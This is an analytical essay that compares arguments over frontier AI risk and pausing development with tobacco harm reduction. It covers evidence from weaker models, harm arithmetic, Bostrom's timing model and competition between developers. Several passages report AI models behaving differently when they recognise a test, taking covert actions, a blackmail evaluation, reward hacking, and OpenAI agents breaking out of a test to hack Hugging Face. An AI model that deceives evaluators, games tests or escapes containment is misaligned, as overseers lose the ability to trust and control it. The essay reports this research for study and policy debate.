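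Regulators have managed well with AI that changes slowly. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them in radiology, but none that use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, thinks the agency can judge the authorised devices partly because most use fixed algorithms. A manufacturer that expects to update its device can ask the FDA to approve a plan for the changes in advance. Writing such a plan would be difficult for a frontier developer, which often learns what a new model can do only after training it.

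Comparison groups are easy to arrange as long as the question is about models. Researchers can give two companies' models the same thousand tasks and count how often each one cheats. Anthropic's blackmail test compared models in this way. So a careful company can produce evidence that its current model behaves better than a rival's.

The careful builders' larger claim is that their presence lowers the total risk. Nobody can test that in this way, because there is no second world without them to compare with ours. Tobacco researchers have a milder version of this problem when they ask whether vapes draw teenagers into nicotine, since they can't assign different laws to different countries. But Australia, England and the United States have chosen different laws, and researchers can see what happened in each. The frontier developers all compete in one world market, so researchers can't make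 a similar comparison for AI.

### When do results from weaker systems carry over?

The danger that most worries careful builders and pause advocates comes from systems that don't exist yet, so every test so far has used weaker ones. Whether the results will hold for superintelligence is therefore a central question, and Geoffrey Irving doubts anyone can answer it in time. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was then chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In an October essay for *TIME*, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the number is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

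He explained more of his reasoning to Tom Reed in a podcast interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026). The leading companies all plan to train good character into their models, use capable models to supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this combination could work. But the evidence for it comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects, and people can usually tell when such a model has done its work badly. Once models are better than their supervisors, models will increasingly decide what counts as good work when a company trains the next generation. Irving expects behaviour to change at that point, and he doesn't think current experiments show in which direction.

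Irving and Dario Amodei were already arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it got bigger. Irving doubts this partly because of a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow, which his team had trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they later taught it to write poetry, the good behaviour didn't carry over to the new task, and it would readily write racist poems while still answering questions politely.

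Sparrow dates from about 2022, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better. His team also noticed the problem easily, because anyone can recognise a racist poem. A flaw in a long piece of research that no human fully understands would be much harder to notice.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, takes a view somewhere in between. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects current fixes to keep helping for the next few generations of models. These include better automatic graders and measures against reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. For superintelligence, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working. This seems reasonable, because a result is more likely to hold for the next model, which its developer will train in much the same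 way, than for a system several generations later that other AIs have helped to design.

Drug developers have a similar problem when they move from animals to people. In 2006, six healthy volunteers at a London hospital received an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six needed intensive care, though they survived. Researchers later traced the reaction to a difference between human and monkey immune cells. Animal tests are still useful because developers follow them with small, closely watched trials in people. AI developers can also release a model to a few users first, which catches ordinary faults but offers little protection against a system that could do irreversible damage at its first opportunity.

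Researchers can simulate a situation in which an AI could get away with betraying them and watch what it does. But *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they need a theory of how AI minds work to say that the simulation resembles the real thing, and another of how those minds change as they become superintelligent. Nobody has tested either theory. Every safety test relies on some theory, and people who expect vapes to cause less cancer than cigarettes over 40 years are reasoning from lower exposure to lower risk. But toxicologists have checked the link between dose and disease in many substances over many decades, while AI researchers have nothing comparable for minds cleverer than their own.

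Because of this uncertainty, tests on today's models can't show whether a careful company's superintelligence would be safe or dangerous. Bad results therefore don't justify near-certainty of disaster. The uncertainty also adds to the worry that a pause might never end, since tests on weak systems may never supply the proof of safety that some advocates require.

Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, plans to look for another source of evidence using mathematics and small experiments that imitate the problems of supervising a system stronger than its supervisor. Finding a fundamental obstacle to one family of training methods would be useful because companies could then abandon those methods, so Resolution isn't necessarily aiming for a full proof of safety. Results from small experiments may not hold at larger scale, though. Anthropic found that the results of its automated research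 on weak supervisors did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### Models that recognise a test

A vape gives off the same vapour whether or not a chemist is measuring it, but an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the user. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that believing it was being tested made the model behave better. So some of the improvement might disappear outside tests, and nobody could say exactly how much.

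Light cigarettes caused a similar error, because smoking machines measured less tar than smokers inhaled. Tobacco researchers corrected it by taking measurements from smokers. The nearest equivalent for AI is to study models during ordinary use, when there are fewer signs of a test. This should reveal frequent faults, but it would probably miss a model that behaved well for years because it had not yet had an opportunity to gain much by misbehaving.

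Rost thinks that even complete access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem. This may be too pessimistic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This gave them a way to detect misbehaviour that might not show up when the model recognises a test, though they could not be sure that they had suppressed all of the relevant activity.

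Tests can also do damage, as OpenAI's cybersecurity test did in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated their hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. A realistic test has to let a more capable model do more, so people outside the test depend more on its containment.

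### Harms that researchers can test now

Some of the harms people fear from AI involve a person using a model to do something dangerous, and researchers can still study those in much the same way as Hajek studied vapes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

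This is real evidence, and more reassuring than many people had expected, but it has limits that a tobacco researcher would recognise. Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers had already replaced them when the paper came out. A regulator who relied on the trial today would be assuming that newer models help no more than those did.

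The solution is to repeat such trials often, which is expensive but possible. A careful company could also test its model with and without its safeguards and publish the difference. If the model did better than its rivals, the company could claim to offer a less harmful product in roughly the sense that a vape maker can. The comparison with vaping is most useful for these harms and least useful for loss of control over a superintelligence.

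### Safer designs

Vapes are safer than cigarettes because nothing burns, so supporters of harm reduction could expect them to kill fewer people without waiting 40 years for death statistics. There is no such simple reason to expect a careful company's frontier model to be safer. Its developer may train it better and watch it more closely, but if the training failed, it would have the same kind of abilities as a reckless company's model. In that respect it is more like a filtered cigarette than a vape, although filters mostly failed and safety training does change how models behave. A company that leaves the source of danger in its product still needs stronger evidence of safety than one that removes it.

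Some researchers do want to build AI without the dangerous part. The most established option is narrow AI, which does one job. One example is AlphaFold, the protein tool that Hendrycks would exempt from a pause. Every two years, teams in a competition called CASP predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the teams can't know the answers in advance. In 2020 there was little doubt about which predictions were right, and AlphaFold's were about as accurate as laboratory measurements for most of the proteins.

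Narrow tools can still be misused, for instance to design a toxin, but nobody expects AlphaFold to deceive its operators. However, it can't write software or run a business, and AI customers increasingly want systems that can do a whole day's work by themselves. Narrow AI is somewhat like the nicotine patch, which is well tested but which many smokers find a poor substitute for a cigarette.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, has proposed a more ambitious alternative called "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes the design, and he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to build it. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would have broad knowledge but no goals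 of its own, and it would not pursue plans. People could use it for research, or to check other AIs by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause serious harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

This proposal has the same form as the case for vapes. Its designers try to provide the benefits of AI without the pursuit of goals, which they think causes the harm. If it worked, it would be a much better counterpart to the vape than any model a frontier company sells today.

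The evidence for Scientist AI is much thinner than the evidence for e-cigarettes. The 2025 paper offers arguments and a research plan, not a trial of a large system. Herbert Gilbert, an American inventor, patented a smokeless cigarette in 1965 that warmed moist, flavoured air, but no company brought it to market. Scientist AI is closer to that patent than to the e-cigarettes that Hajek's patients took home. It also isn't certain that Scientist AI would remain free of agency. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. If people used it to check other AIs, they would still have to know that its predictions were reliable about agents more capable than any they had tested.

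Still, the proposal weakens the idea that the only options are careful agents, reckless agents and nothing. Governments could fund and test a safer alternative, and a pause limited to the most capable agents would give them time.

### Who holds the evidence

Part of the evidence that vapes are less toxic comes from companies that sell them. *The Chemical Complexity of e-Cigarette Aerosols*, written largely by scientists at British American Tobacco, found that levels of nine priority toxicants were around 99% lower than in cigarette smoke. Readers who distrust the industry because of its history don't have to take the company's word for this, because any laboratory can buy the same product and a smoking machine and repeat the test. The independent studies arrived at nearly the same figure.

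Outsiders exposed the harm of cigarettes in the same way. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer by asking hospital patients in London about their habits, with no help from the manufacturers. The companies kept their own knowledge hidden for longer, particularly what they knew about addiction and how people really smoked light cigarettes. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents.

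The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote in 2025 at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cites this history as a case in which companies' secrecy delayed regulation and left the courts to deal with the consequences. The report argues that a government shouldn't have to rely on the honesty of whoever has the data. It therefore recommends that AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, that governments collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. It does not accuse AI companies of a similar conspiracy.

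AI companies have been more open than cigarette makers were. They publish long reports about their models' faults, including embarrassing ones such as the blackmail test. But in one way they have more control over the evidence. Researchers could study smokers' lungs without the cigarette makers' help. An outsider can rent access to a released AI model, but can't examine its training records or test a stronger model that the company hasn't released.

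The investigation of the July incident shows how much outside investigators depend on the company's cooperation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published 91 pages, and METR says that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public's account of what happened before and after those dates comes from OpenAI's own report. A cigarette company of the 1950s would probably not have invited its critics in at all. Still, OpenAI chose the period to be examined, which an air-crash investigator would be unlikely to let an airline do.

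The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. Irving would also like many of the safety researchers at AI companies to move into government. At the UK institute, he found that officials abroad paid more attention to research by METR or Apollo when a government body presented it alongside its own research.

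California acted on some of the report's advice in September 2025. Its law SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. The law does not require outside testing before release, so companies that want to sell the strongest models still decide who may test them beforehand.

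## Gradual harm and irreversible catastrophe

Smoking injures people one at a time, usually over decades. Researchers who know roughly how harmful a vape is compared with a cigarette can therefore estimate the effect of a whole country's smokers switching, and correct the estimate as they learn more. They could in theory do the same calculation for a superintelligence that might kill everyone, but the result would be much harder to use.

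### The arithmetic of harm reduction

The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of an American report on tobacco, uses a formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter:

total harm = harm per use × amount each user uses × number of users

A safer product does less harm per use, but people who hear that it is safer may be more willing to start, less keen to quit and more likely to relapse. Drivers behave somewhat similarly. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that people in safer cars drove more dangerously, enough to cancel the benefit. Later researchers agreed that drivers speed more in safer cars, but found that deaths still fall. Chirinko and Harper estimated in 1993 that air bags cut road deaths by 14–26%, even though more pedestrians and cyclists died.

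In 2001 Lynn Kozlowski and colleagues named the break-even point, at which an increase in use exactly cancels a gain in safety, the "risk/use equilibrium". If a product causes a fraction *x* of the harm of smoking, each smoker who switches removes 1 − *x* of a smoker's harm and each new user adds *x*. It therefore takes (1 − *x*)/*x* new users to cancel the benefit of one smoker switching. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* applies this formula to smokeless tobacco.

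Suppose a country has 30 million smokers, and half of them switch to vapes that are 5% as harmful as cigarettes. The total harm would fall by 47.5%. Each switch removes 95% of a smoker's harm and each new vaper adds only 5%, so 19 people who had never smoked would have to start vaping to cancel the gain from one switch. Canceling the gain from all 15 million switches would take 285 million new vapers, which is more than the adult population of the United States.

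All these inputs are assumptions, and researchers dispute the 5%. The figure dates from 2014, when David Nutt and a panel of experts scored nicotine products largely by judgement. An English health agency then told the public that vaping was around 95% less harmful than smoking, and *The Lancet* criticised the agency for relying on such weak evidence. The table shows how much the answer depends on the 5%.

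| Assumed harm of vaping, relative to smoking | Total harm after 15 million switch | New vapers needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.75 units | 285 million |
| 20% | 18 units | 60 million |
| 50% | 22.5 units | 15 million |

Even if vaping were 20% as harmful as smoking, rather than 5%, vapes would probably still do more good than harm in this country. New vapers who go on to smoke are a bigger problem. If one in twenty did, about 146 million new vapers would cancel the gain, compared with 285 million if none did.

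Estimates for other products are similarly reassuring. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a model in which 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to offset the benefit of one smoker switching to it. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* considers a country where every adult inhales nicotine without smoke. If this carried a tenth of the risk of smoking, total harm would be half that in a country where a fifth of adults smoke. *Investigating the population health impact of an oral tobacco–derived nicotine pouch product* calculates that uptake by young people would have to rise by more than 4,800% to cancel the benefit of one brand of pouch. The model comes from Altria, which sells the pouches, and the result holds only if adults keep switching at the assumed rate.

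### The same cut in an extinction risk

Suppose a reckless developer's superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that a careful developer could cut this by the same 95%, to 1%. These numbers are assumptions too, and there is no evidence that care would help so much. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability) falls from 1.64 billion to 82 million.

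This would be an enormous improvement, but it would still leave 82 million expected deaths, about as many as tobacco causes worldwide in ten or twelve years. In the imaginary country with vapes, the actual harm would probably be near 15.75 units if the assumptions were right. The death toll in the AI example, however, could not be anywhere near 82 million, because either nobody would die or everyone would. A planner who looked only at expected deaths would miss this difference and might rank AI and tobacco close together.

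The 1% also applies to only one launch. If developers took a 1% risk fifty times, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A safety standard that looks strict for one system could therefore be much too lax for an industry that releases new ones every few months.

The launches are also assumed to be independent, which is probably wrong. If the 1% mostly reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a common training method works at all, surviving the first launch would be good evidence that the next would be safe too, and the total risk might stay close to 1%. But later systems would be more capable, so each launch could be riskier than the one before. The true total depends on how much the launches have in common, which nobody knows.

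### Averages, early victims and second chances

If each of 30 million smokers had an independent 50% chance of dying from the habit, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 10,000 of 15 million. No one can say which smokers will die, but a health minister can plan for the total. When everyone shares a single risk of death, either all of them die or none do, so there is no predictable total to plan for.

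This contrast can be overdone, because smokers share some risks too. If vapes turn out to be 20% as harmful as cigarettes, that will be true for every vaper at once. But people would fall ill at different times, so doctors would notice the early cases and governments could change the rules. Even the mistake over low-tar cigarettes came to light, though only after decades and many deaths. Governments can also reverse a policy because of a smaller problem. Britain banned single-use vapes in June 2025, partly because so many teenagers were using them.

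An AI disaster that killed a million people would also leave survivors who could investigate it and shut the remaining systems down. But developers can't learn by trial and error from disasters so large that nobody could do this afterwards, including ones in which people survived but permanently lost control.

For any one person, a 1% chance that everyone dies is no more dangerous than a lottery that kills 82 million people at random. The lottery would be horrifying, but more than 8 billion people would be left to find out who had organised it and make sure that nobody did it again.

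### Expected value and precaution

An insurer can safely rely on expected value because it has sold thousands of policies, so bad luck with one customer barely matters, and it has records of past accidents to work from. Human extinction could not be offset by better luck elsewhere, and there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as an ordinary technology, add that the risk can't be calculated from a precise model either, as the odds in poker can. Estimates of the risk are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

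But people still have to decide what to do, and refusing to state a probability doesn't make it zero. Expected value can still be a reasonable guide to a single gamble, provided it counts everything that matters, and counting only deaths may leave a lot out. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99%, because it would also end all future generations. Someone who agrees with Parfit can still use expected value, but must treat extinction as far worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths. The 1% risk of extinction then looks much worse than 82 million deaths from tobacco.

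Waiting can also be justified without any special fear of disaster. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974 that keeping a choice open is valuable when the decision can't be undone and better information is on its way. Suppose experts put the risk at 1% because they give even odds to two theories, one in which the system is harmless and one in which it has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If a year's research would show which theory is right, waiting a year would let them avoid the 2% gamble. This works only if researchers can find out which theory is right, which is uncertain while they can test only weaker systems.

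Precaution goes further by giving the worst outcome extra weight even when no new information is coming. Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that this is reasonable when people cannot put reliable probabilities on a realistic threat, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care fairly little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Pause advocates could say that frontier AI meets all of these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that the threat is realistic enough, and Nick Bostrom would deny that the gains are small.

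Critics of precaution, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that it can rule out every option, even waiting, since waiting has its own worst cases. Governments have also restricted harmless things out of caution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes how the US government once used export controls to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but think a government needs stronger reasons when it acts before there is clear evidence of harm, restricts people who aren't to blame or bypasses normal lawmaking. This burden of proof is sensible, and the encryption example shows the harm a needless restriction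 can do. But no one thought encryption might kill everybody, so the example is little help in judging how strong the reasons must be when the possible harm is extinction.

### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against planning around catastrophe. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Companies may invent better models quickly, but turning them into useful products takes much longer, and reorganising work around them takes longer still. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

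Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Hospitals and regulators learn from failures like this and are slow to trust the next product.

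They think the same process would weed out a dangerously misaligned AI. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and secure operating systems, which give some protection whether the attacker is a person or a machine.

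If they are right, the harms to worry about most are job losses in particular occupations, discrimination, surveillance and growing inequality. These build up as people use AI more, and governments can measure them and respond. The tobacco model then fits AI quite well, including the point that wider use can outweigh a reduction in harm per user. A company that made its product half as harmful and three times as popular would increase the total harm by half.

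Some evidence supports the view in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects will be gradual. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with the paper about safety, accepted in 2026 that growth and employment in the United States still looked roughly as one would expect with an ordinary new technology. The paper's account of what AI can do has proved less accurate. In 2025 it described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest, and by the end of that year Claude was helping to write most of Anthropic's code.

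*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the risk to come from deploying AI, where slow adoption gives people time to react. But in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out in their 2026 essay that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They could fairly reply that people discovered the break-in, investigated it and survived, which is how societies normally learn to handle a technology.

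Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome, and say they haven't tried to estimate probabilities. Someone can agree with them about the median and still think there is a 1% or even a 10% chance of extinction, because a median doesn't measure the risk of unlikely extremes. To rule out those extremes, Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate claim that catastrophic misalignment is speculative.

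Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk of an asteroid strike. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2% reflected only how imprecisely they had measured its path. Further observations resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor think the misalignment risk could similarly turn out to be zero once researchers know more, whereas the risk of nuclear war will stay uncertain however long anyone studies it.

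This distinction is useful, but it supports waiting at least as much as carrying on. Astronomers had seven years to study YR4, and studying it didn't bring it any closer. AI companies, however, do much of their research by building more capable systems. If the astronomers could have chosen when the asteroid arrived, they would surely have finished measuring its path first.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still oppose most attempts to restrict who can build powerful AI. They expect such restrictions to leave a few companies in control, so that one leak or one flaw in a widely used model could affect everyone. They would rather spread the defences widely, as people did with computer security. This argument is good when damage is local and repairable, but weaker when a single failure could be beyond repair, because the defences would have to work the first time.

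### Gradual harms that add up

Harm can also build up slowly and still be irreversible. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock could make it collapse. Manipulation might erode trust in the news while cyberattacks disrupt basic services and automation unsettles the economy, each making the others harder to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in slow harms, but they think these are unlikely to become existential, and they blame ordinary capitalism more than hostile attackers.

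*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a more gradual catastrophe. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of that work better and more cheaply, they would have less reason to care what people wanted. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. Each company that replaced its staff would be making a sensible business decision, but people could end up with too little power to reverse the result.

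The total-harm formula handles this badly because it treats the harm per use as a fixed number. Accountants whose firm replaces them with AI can find jobs elsewhere unless every other firm does the same, so the harm from each replacement depends on how many others there are. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, similarly criticizes regulations that sort AI systems into risk categories, because companies adapt to the categories and the harm may move to where regulators aren't looking. Paz does not measure how often this happens.

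Careful developers would also do little to prevent accumulating harm by making their models safer, and could even add to it. A well-behaved model can replace an accountant at least as easily as a badly behaved one, and customers may adopt it sooner because they trust it more. But slow harms leave time to notice and respond, and voters who still have power can tax automation or share its profits. Nobody has shown that they would fail to act in time. Kulveit and colleagues show how a society could lose control gradually, but not how likely that is.

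### Bostrom's surgery

The strongest case for accepting a large risk of catastrophe comes from Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is old age and disease. About 170,000 people die every day from these and other causes. Tobacco control has a very different baseline, because a smoker who gives up nicotine escapes most of the danger, while people who never build superintelligence will still die.

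Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them an average of 1,400 more years. If the only options are to launch immediately or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

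The interesting question is when to launch, since safety research could lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If *p* is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for many other combinations, including these:

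| Risk removed by each year of research | Initial risk 1% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of what remains | Launch now | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research is reducing it at a moderate pace, because very fast research is soon finished and very slow research achieves too little to justify the wait. Under the formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save about as much expected life as people would lose by waiting.

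In Bostrom's model, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, and so does disliking gambles with one's life. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, with the length of the pause depending on the results of safety tests.

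The model simplifies by giving children the same yearly chance of dying as their grandparents, which overstates the deaths. Its death rate of 1/40 means that about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.76% of the world's population. With a death rate of 0.76%, the best delay in the example above is about eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 6% instead of 19%. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than eleven years, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Still, the case for hurrying is a good deal weaker than the table suggests. The lower death rate probably matters less for Bostrom's later model, in which most of the safety gains come early in the pause.

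The surgery analogy also has a problem. Heart surgeons got better by operating on thousands of patients, some of whom died, and a patient today can ask how earlier ones fared. Superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people who had refused it, with no earlier cases to learn from.

Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong mostly objected to what the model leaves out. Some said that many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and would not trade this for a chance to live 1,400 years. Others said that some outcomes could be worse than death, for instance if a few people controlled the AI and ruled everyone else forever. Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence, though Bostrom agrees that slower ageing could justify a much longer wait.

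Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this as the right view all things considered, but that it is useful to work out what one moral perspective implies before combining it with others. That is fair, and his earlier work shows how much the perspective matters. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. But Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom does favour speed until a system is ready, but he also recommends a pause afterwards and says his paper doesn't support any particular policy.

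Carlsmith reaches the opposite judgement, that the benefits alone don't currently justify building superintelligence, partly because he also counts the future of civilisation. But part of the disagreement is numerical, because he estimates the harm from delay using the real death rate, which is less than a third of the rate in Bostrom's model. So someone who cared only about people alive today could still want to wait several years, if research really would remove a tenth of the risk each year.

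## Rival developers and why smokers are not competitors

Campaigners for abstinence ask smokers to give up nicotine, while campaigners for a pause ask companies to stop making a product. The comparison with vaping therefore treats producers as consumers and overlooks the competition between them. A smoker who switches to vapes doesn't make cigarettes any more or less deadly for other people, but when a company starts or stops developing frontier AI, its rivals may speed up, slow down, hire its engineers or cut a month of safety testing.

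Smokers do influence one another, often for the better. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who studied three decades of records from a social network in Massachusetts, found in 2008 that people whose husband or wife quit were 67% less likely to smoke. An AI company that quits can't count on the same effect. Its rivals might follow its example, or they might take its customers, as Karnofsky expects.

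### What smokers do when flavoured vapes disappear

Seven American states and more than 385 localities have restricted sales of flavoured vapes, mostly to protect teenagers. *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2026) matched these rules to shop sales between January 2018 and March 2023. The share of Americans living under such rules rose from 1.3% to 38% during that time, according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco purchases rise following restrictions on e-cigarette sales, study finds* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the analysis. This let the study compare places that had adopted a rule with places that hadn't, adjusting for taxes, unemployment and limits on menthol cigarettes.

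For every 0.7 ml vape pod that went unsold because of the rules, shops sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes. Vape makers have claimed that one pod is equivalent to a pack of 20 cigarettes. If that is right, the rules reduced harm only if vaping is more than 55–75% as harmful as smoking. *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026) cites a survey in which experts' average estimate was 37%.

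The sales data leave out vape shops, websites and illegal sellers. Some vapers probably switched to these, so vaping may have fallen by less than recorded sales did, which would make the rules look worse. But five years of sales data can't measure the lifelong benefit to a teenager who never starts.

Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canada, where flavour restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6% even though Canada regulates cigarettes more strictly. Two of the three researchers also worked on the American study, however. UC San Diego (2026) reports on an analysis of 2.8 million school students in California that found no sign that bans on flavoured tobacco increased smoking. In places with bans, 6.2% of students vaped, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. But school students may respond differently from adults who already depend on nicotine.

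Friedman and colleagues found that customers substituted one product for another, but these customers were not competing with each other. Someone who could no longer buy a mango vape chose another vape, cigarettes or neither. Nobody bought cigarettes to get them before someone else did, so a health department can estimate the effect of a flavour restriction by adding up individual choices.

Some of this carries over to AI. If Anthropic closed, most of its customers would probably switch to OpenAI or Google, so careful developers can fairly cite the vaping evidence as a warning. But those customers' money would help pay for the rivals' next models. Cigarette sales provide no evidence about how the rivals would spend that money, or whether they would take more time over safety with one fewer competitor.

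### Tobacco companies compete too

Companies that sell nicotine do react to rules and to each other. After the US government restricted flavours in 2020, manufacturers moved them into disposable vapes, which the restrictions didn't cover. Vape sales rose by 47% between 2019 and 2023, according to Truth Initiative (2025), a group that campaigns against youth smoking and vaping. Some companies sell both cigarettes and vapes. British American Tobacco, for example, makes Lucky Strike and Vuse, so it can profit whether or not a smoker switches.

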